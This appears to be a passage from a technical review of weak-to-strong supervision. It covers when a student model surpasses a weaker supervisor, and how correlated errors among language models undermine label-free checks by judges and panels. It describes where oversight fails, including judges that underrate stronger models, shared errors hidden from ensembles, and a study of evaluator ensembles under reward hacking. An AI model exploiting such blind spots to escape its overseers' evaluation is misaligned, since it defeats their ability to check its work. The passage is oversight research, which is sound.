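The supervisor's blind spots can also limit what the student learns. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that they put an immediate ceiling on the student's performance, even on things it could otherwise have learned. In the model of *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), the student can't recover a factor missing from the supervisor's labels, however much it imitates them. Oh and colleagues' students learned a clue that their supervisor couldn't use, but only because the supervisor's labels still carried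 information about it.

### Knowing how the supervisor was trained

If we know the supervisor's training rule, for instance that it is a least-squares fit to the truth using certain features, we can infer part of the truth from its predictions. If we knew that a supervisor halves every true coefficient, we could recover the true coefficients by doubling the supervisor's. We still couldn't infer any part of the truth that has no effect on the supervisor's predictions.

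Li and Cai prove that such a rule identifies the gain if and only if the student's predictions contain nothing in those hidden directions. A student that meets this condition can't beat a single supervisor that is a perfect least-squares fit, because the student's predictions stay within the space of the supervisor's features, where the supervisor is already the best predictor.

A student that uses different features from its supervisor might outperform it, but agreement data can then no longer show whether it has. Suppose the supervisor uses a feature u and the student a feature k, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The supervisor, fitted to the truth, predicts 0.8u, and the student, fitted to the supervisor, predicts 0.64k. If the truth is k, the supervisor's mean squared error is 0.36 and the student's is 0.13. If the truth is 0.8u, the supervisor makes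 no errors and the student's mean squared error is 0.23. A perfect least-squares supervisor would predict 0.8u in both cases, so knowing that it was trained this way doesn't tell us which case holds.

### What a few true labels add

Only the average of f(W − S) is missing, so we can estimate it from a small number of true labels. We multiply each label by W − S for that case and average the results, which gives an unbiased estimate. In Li and Cai's two worlds, a single noiseless label is enough, because the truth times v is always positive in the first world and always negative in the second.

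Real labels are noisier and real gains are smaller, and both increase the number of labels required. That number grows with the variance of the noise and with the inverse square of the gain we want to detect, so detecting half the gain takes four times as many labels. The number doesn't depend on how many features the student has. Checking many supervisors at once takes more labels if the comparisons differ. In Li and Cai's simulations, the requirement rose from 175 to 749 labels as the number of unrelated comparisons grew from 2 to 256, but stayed at about 100 when all the comparisons were duplicates.

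### Expansion and robustness

Another explanation of why students improve is that they treat similar cases alike. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) study a supervisor that uses a crude rule to label film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words could copy this rule perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words. A student that gives a review and its paraphrases the same answer can't copy the rule as easily, because a paraphrase may lack the word that led the supervisor to mislabel the review.

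The first property Lang and colleagues need is robustness, which means that the student answers a case and its neighbours, here paraphrases, in the same way. The second is a form of expansion, which generalises the condition used for co-training. Among reviews with the same true label, if a set contains a large enough share p of the reviews the supervisor labelled correctly, the set's neighbours must include more than a share c × p of the reviews the supervisor labelled wrongly. If c is 0.8 and a robust student is right on 90% of the correctly labelled reviews, it must also be right on at least 72% of the mislabelled ones.

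For a perfectly robust student, and within one true class, their theorem implies that

student's error rate ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the supervisor's error rate in that class. The student is therefore ahead if D is below 1.5cα. Under the misfit inequality, more disagreement means a larger guaranteed gain, but here it weakens the guarantee. The student has to disagree often enough to correct the mislabelled cases, and any further disagreement may be new mistakes. With α = 0.3 and c = 0.8, it must disagree on at least 24% of cases, and the theorem guarantees an improvement up to 36%.

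Lang and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier built on a pre-trained sentence model. They generated paraphrases with language models and used true labels to measure c.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion, c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Supervisor's error rate, α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Disagreement rate, D | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Largest D with a guaranteed gain | 0.14 | 0.25 |
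| Student's error rate, worst of five runs | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews and was slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. This matches the theorem, which guaranteed an improvement only on negative reviews. But the search used to measure c may have missed the worst sets of reviews, and two classes from one dataset are a weak test.

### Too much training data, or the wrong mixture

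In the simulations by Oh and colleagues described earlier, some students that perfectly fitted their training labels beat the supervisor and others didn't. Oh and colleagues also prove that, when data are scarce, the outcome depends on whether the student has seen enough examples of the hard clue relative to the noise. The misfit on the training cases is close to zero either way, so it can't show whether the student beat the supervisor.

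More data don't always help either. Oh and colleagues had networks decide whether pairs of handwritten digits were odd or even, with some digits dimmed to make them hard to read. On average, the student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its supervisor when trained on 500 of the supervisor's labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500, though results varied a lot between runs. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) prove a similar pattern for linear regression in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Even a student with no more capacity than its supervisor outperforms it exactly when the number of supervisor-labelled cases falls within an intermediate range. Below that range the student learns too little, and above it the student also learns the supervisor's noise.

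Whether the student outperforms its supervisor also depends on the mix of cases in their training data. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, consider tasks such as telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. Animals on an unusual background form a minority group. The student trains on data labelled by the supervisor, and the minority share in that data may differ from the share in the supervisor's own training data. Given enough labels, the student always outperforms its supervisor if the shares are equal, but it can do worse if they differ, even with unlimited labels.

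Their formulas simplify when student and supervisor represent the background in unrelated ways and the student has unlimited data. Let ℓ, u and t be the minority shares in the supervisor's training data, the student's training data and the test data. Up to a common factor,

supervisor's error = p + r(t − ℓ)²

student's error = 1 + r(u − ℓ)²

Here p reflects how complicated the supervisor's representation of the background is, and r reflects how different the groups are. Suppose p = 2, r = 20, ℓ = 0.4, and half the test data are from the minority group. If u is also 0.4, the supervisor's error is 2.2 and the student's is 1. If u is 0.1, the student's error rises to 2.8, which is worse than the supervisor's.

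This is consistent with the misfit inequality, which applies to the population the student trains on. If the test data also had a minority share of 0.1, the supervisor's error would be 3.8 and the student would outperform it. A guarantee for ordinary programs may therefore not hold for the unusual ones we most want to check.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in four sets of images. When the supervisor had trained on unbalanced data, students gained on all four sets if their own data were equally unbalanced. Giving them more balanced data reduced the gain.

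### Which premises we can check without true labels

| Premise | What we can check |
|---|---|
| The student's class is convex | We can tell from how the student is built and trained. |
| The student minimises the misfit | We can measure the misfit on new cases and see whether further training lowers it. |
| The student's class contains the truth | Agreement data alone can't confirm this. |
| The supervisor followed a known training rule | Training records may show this, but Li and Cai note that unlabelled data can't verify it. |
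| The student is robust | We can compare its answers to a case and its paraphrases. |
| Correctly labelled cases expand to mislabelled ones | We need to know which of the supervisor's labels are wrong. |
| The training and test data have the same mixture | We can count the groups, if we know which ones matter and can recognise them. |

We can sometimes refute the misfit inequality's premises if we know the supervisor's error from another source. The student's error can't be negative, so the inequality implies that the misfit is never larger than the supervisor's error. In the plane example where the truth is 4 and 8, the misfit is 4 and the supervisor's error is zero, so at least one premise is false. But a misfit below the supervisor's error doesn't show that the premises are true. In the first of Li and Cai's two worlds, the misfit is 1 and the supervisor's error is 3.25, but the student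 is still worse than the supervisor.

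## How correlated the errors of language models are in practice

In world B, the student copies all of the supervisor's errors and disagrees only where the supervisor is right. This is possible but sounds unlikely. Researchers can measure how often something like it happens only on questions with known answers. If an assumption fails on those questions, there is reason to doubt it, but even if it holds, it may still fail on questions nobody can check, which are probably harder for the student, the supervisor and any judge.

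### Students and their supervisors

In 2023, Burns and colleagues measured how often students agreed with their supervisors, using models from the GPT-4 family. After ordinary training, the students' agreement rate was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which means those students had learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. On yes/no tasks, the disagreement rate D was therefore below the supervisor's error rate e_W, which cannot happen under conditional independence if the supervisor is right at least half the time in each class.

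The researchers then added a term to the training that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. This mainly reduced how often the student copied the supervisor's mistakes. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few of the most successful settings, agreement with the supervisor fell below the student's own accuracy. On a yes/no task, that happens exactly when the student repeats less than half of the supervisor's errors, which is what Xu and colleagues assume. Their assumption therefore seems to have failed in most of these experiments, even though nearly all the students outperformed their supervisors.

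Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues doubt that this will last, because a superhuman model may be very good at predicting what people would say. They therefore simulated supervisors whose errors were easier or harder to copy. In one experiment, on science exam questions, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's errors with random ones at the same rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In another experiment, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, and the average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 without it.

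So we can predict little about what the student will learn if we know only the supervisor's error rate. Human errors on a task that nobody can check might resemble those in either simulation, though habits such as preferring a confident tone look easy for a student to copy.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with openly available models. Each of four supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) taught three students (7 to 9 billion) on 15 tasks. On average, the supervisors were right on 79.2% of questions and the students they trained on 82.5%. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on true labels got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time.

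Goel and colleagues wanted to know whether a student gains more from a supervisor that makes different mistakes. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, compares two models' agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show. It also takes account of the models' confidence and of which wrong answer each one gives. For plain yes/no answers it reduces to

similarity = 1 − D / (e_S + e_W − 2e_S·e_W)

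which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical answers. They measured it before training and compared it with how much the student then improved on its own starting accuracy. The correlation was −0.85, so students gained more from supervisors unlike themselves. Much of this came from differences in accuracy between the two models. After controlling for those, the correlation was −0.35, which is too weak to predict the result for a particular pair.

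We might measure the similarity of a trained student and its supervisor on a labelled task and assume it is the same on an unlabelled one. If we know D and e_W, each value of this similarity gives a single student error rate, which isn't true of the error correlation. But the similarity has to be accurate. In the main example, where e_W is 0.3 and D is 0.2, a similarity of 0.50 implies a student error rate of 0.25, which is better than the supervisor's, while a similarity of 0.55 implies 0.36, which is worse.

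### Models that did not learn from each other

Two models can make the same mistakes for reasons other than a shared supervisor. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Their data covered 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice exam questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models answering 14,042 from Stanford's HELM benchmark.

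| | Same wrong answer, average pair | If models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 60% | 33% |

On HELM, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, as did models with the same architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their errors relative to human ratings were also correlated.

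This measure concerns which wrong answer the models choose, and on yes/no questions it is always 100%. To learn how often their errors fall on the same questions, we need the error correlation. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average of 0.46 among 15 recent models on a mixture of benchmarks. Models' errors are also correlated on numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, a 2026 paper on Fermi estimation, reports correlations of 0.37 to 0.60 between different models' errors across four datasets.

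Choosing a model from another company may reduce the correlation between errors only slightly. In Chen's data, the average correlation was 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 across families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data for online shops, found a larger difference, 0.53 against 0.34. The Fermi estimation paper found no clear difference.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. If the trend continues, it will become harder to find a third judge that is as capable as a strong student and makes different mistakes.

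### Why a model underrates its betters

The joint error rate explains Kim and colleagues' finding, mentioned earlier, that a model used as the answer key overrates less accurate models and underrates more accurate ones. Let V be the judge, S the model it scores, e_SV the share of questions on which both are wrong, and g the share of those on which they give the same wrong answer. The judge wrongly gives credit for the shared wrong answers, and wrongly denies it wherever S is right and V is not. Therefore

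measured accuracy − true accuracy = g·e_SV − (e_V − e_SV)

Suppose the judge V is wrong on 20% of questions and g is 0.6, so that V marks as correct 60% of a model's wrong answers on those questions. If a weak model is wrong on 40% of questions, both might be wrong on 15% of all questions. The model gains 9 points from these shared errors and loses 5 where it is right and V is wrong, so its measured accuracy is 64% instead of 60%. A strong model that is wrong on only 10% of questions can share at most 10 points of error with V. If it shares 8, it gains 4.8 points and loses 12, so its measured accuracy is 82.8% instead of 90%. A perfect model would lose 20 points.

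The judge still ranks these two models correctly, although it shrinks the gap from 30 points to about 19. The order can change if the weaker model shares more errors with the judge. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. It passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

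### Judges that fail where they could not have answered

Equal reliability requires a judge to be right as often when the student is right as when the supervisor is. This is doubtful if the student's advantage comes from questions the judge can't answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested a similar case. They inserted errors into good answers and had a small model revise each answer twice, once with simulated user feedback about the error and once without. They kept the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, and asked a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, which revision was better.

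Gemini chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could also correct the error without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it needed the feedback. Suppose a judge with these accuracies compares a student whose correct answers are all of the second kind with a supervisor whose correct answers are all of the first. If the student is right on 60% of their disagreements, the judge sides with it on 0.6 × 0.722 + 0.4 × 0.123, or 48%. The judge therefore favors the supervisor slightly more often, even though the student is right more often and the judge is far better than chance on both kinds of question.

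A study of solar-cell research comes even closer to our problem, because the judges were checked against an answer key they had not seen. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used 45,441 experimental records to compute the answers to 755 questions. Six systems answered the questions. All used the same language model, Qwen3-14B, but looked up information in different ways.

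Claude Opus 5.5 marked 99.4% of the answers correctly with the answer key and 84.9% without it. Its errors without the key were uneven across systems. It accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from a system that queried the database directly, compared with 6% to 11% of those from the systems that searched text. It therefore estimated the database system's accuracy at 66.4%, when it was actually 52.6%. That system was the most accurate of the six, so the bias favoured the system that should have ranked first. Claude's ranking of the systems had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the true ranking, which corresponds to putting 13 of the 15 pairs in the right order.

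The weaker judges did much worse. Without the answer key, Qwen3-14B and the smaller Qwen3-8B both gave the top rank to the system that looked nothing up, though it was right on only 4.2% of questions. Qwen3-14B was judging answers it had written itself, and it accepted 68% of that system's errors.

### Panels that agree and are wrong

Kohli asked how much information a panel of judges provides. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority opinion of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, and for n judges with average correlation ρ,

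effective number of votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This gives 2.2 votes for the nine judges. By the same formula, 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* were worth about 2.6 votes, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5.

Correlations of this size are enough to make the formula for three predictors with independent errors badly underestimate error rates. Suppose three models are each wrong on 30% of yes/no questions, with a correlation of 0.39 between the errors of every pair. Each pair then agrees on 74% of questions, and the formula gives each model an error rate of only 15%. The correlation can also depend on the true answer. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found pairs of models that shared errors more in one true class than in the other, especially on questions of fact. A method that assumes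 the same dependence in both classes would not account for this difference.

Unanimous agreement among judges is weaker evidence that they are right when their errors are correlated. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9% of those answers were wrong. Judges of the same accuracy with independent errors would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, since people disagree on many of the items. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges of different designs made the same errors even on some items where the human raters were unanimous.

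Chen shows that the error correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often three or more models all fail on the same problem. On a set of competition mathematics problems, 67 models were all wrong on 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The observed rate is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems that every model got wrong.

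If every judge makes the same error, it cannot be detected from their scores alone. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this for numerical scores in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Raising the true quality of some answers and lowering every judge's error on them by the same amount would leave all the scores, and therefore the disagreement between judges, unchanged. Detecting such an error requires an outside check or a further assumption. For example, one version of CARE assumes that the strongest factor shared by the judges is quality.

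### When ranking without labels works

Label-free methods have also had successes. In *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), a panel of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored three other models on science questions without using the answer key. The panel's ranking matched the true one, and its scores were within 2 percentage points of the models' true accuracies. But a random ordering of three models would be right one time in six, and the intervals for the top two overlapped. The three judges agreed on every item, so they shared any mistakes they made.

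Apartsin and Aperstein ran a larger test with thirteen models, from GPT-4o down to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They gave more weight to judges that agreed with the rest of the panel and to questions on which the models' scores differed. Their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.88 for a simple average. This is encouraging for ranking models of very different ability, but a student and its supervisor may be much closer, as in Goel and colleagues' experiment, where the average difference was 3 points.

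The weighting also worked when some judges gave random scores, because those scores didn't agree with any other judge's. It failed when Apartsin and Aperstein added five judges that shared an error to a panel of four good ones. The five formed the majority, received all the weight and reversed the ranking. Several models trained on one supervisor's labels could easily form such a majority.

Unanimous errors are also rare on some tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families never agreed on a wrong answer in 530 mathematics problems. They agreed on an answer marked wrong in 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions, but two of those six answers were actually correct. In one of the real errors, about a particle accelerator, all four models made the same modelling assumption and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Chen's higher figure for mathematics includes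 problems where every model was wrong but their answers differed, and in those cases we can at least tell from the disagreement that some model is wrong.

### How common the difficult worlds are

None of these experiments produced a student like the one in world B. Students usually beat their supervisors, and the losses described earlier, such as those on positive film reviews or with too few handwritten digits, were small. Near-ties are much easier to produce, since it was enough to give the student a supervisor whose mistakes it could easily copy. These results are a reason to expect a modest gain from a capable student on tasks like these, but they don't tell us whether a particular student does better or worse than its supervisor.

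Of the earlier assumptions, non-negative error covariance has the best support. Average error correlations were clearly positive for exam questions, numerical estimates and judgements of text, including among models from different companies. Conditional independence has the weakest support, since the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments often violated it even on ordinary yes/no tasks. It remains reasonable for predictors designed to use different evidence, such as the census networks.

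The case for a third judge depends on the task. For exam questions that the judge can answer itself, the assumption of equal reliability may be close enough to true to rank models that are far apart. The assumption is much less credible for statistics drawn from thousands of papers, or for errors that the judge couldn't have repaired. The same is probably true of code that no person or weaker model can follow, where a judge could prefer the supervisor only because the student's correct answers were too hard for it.
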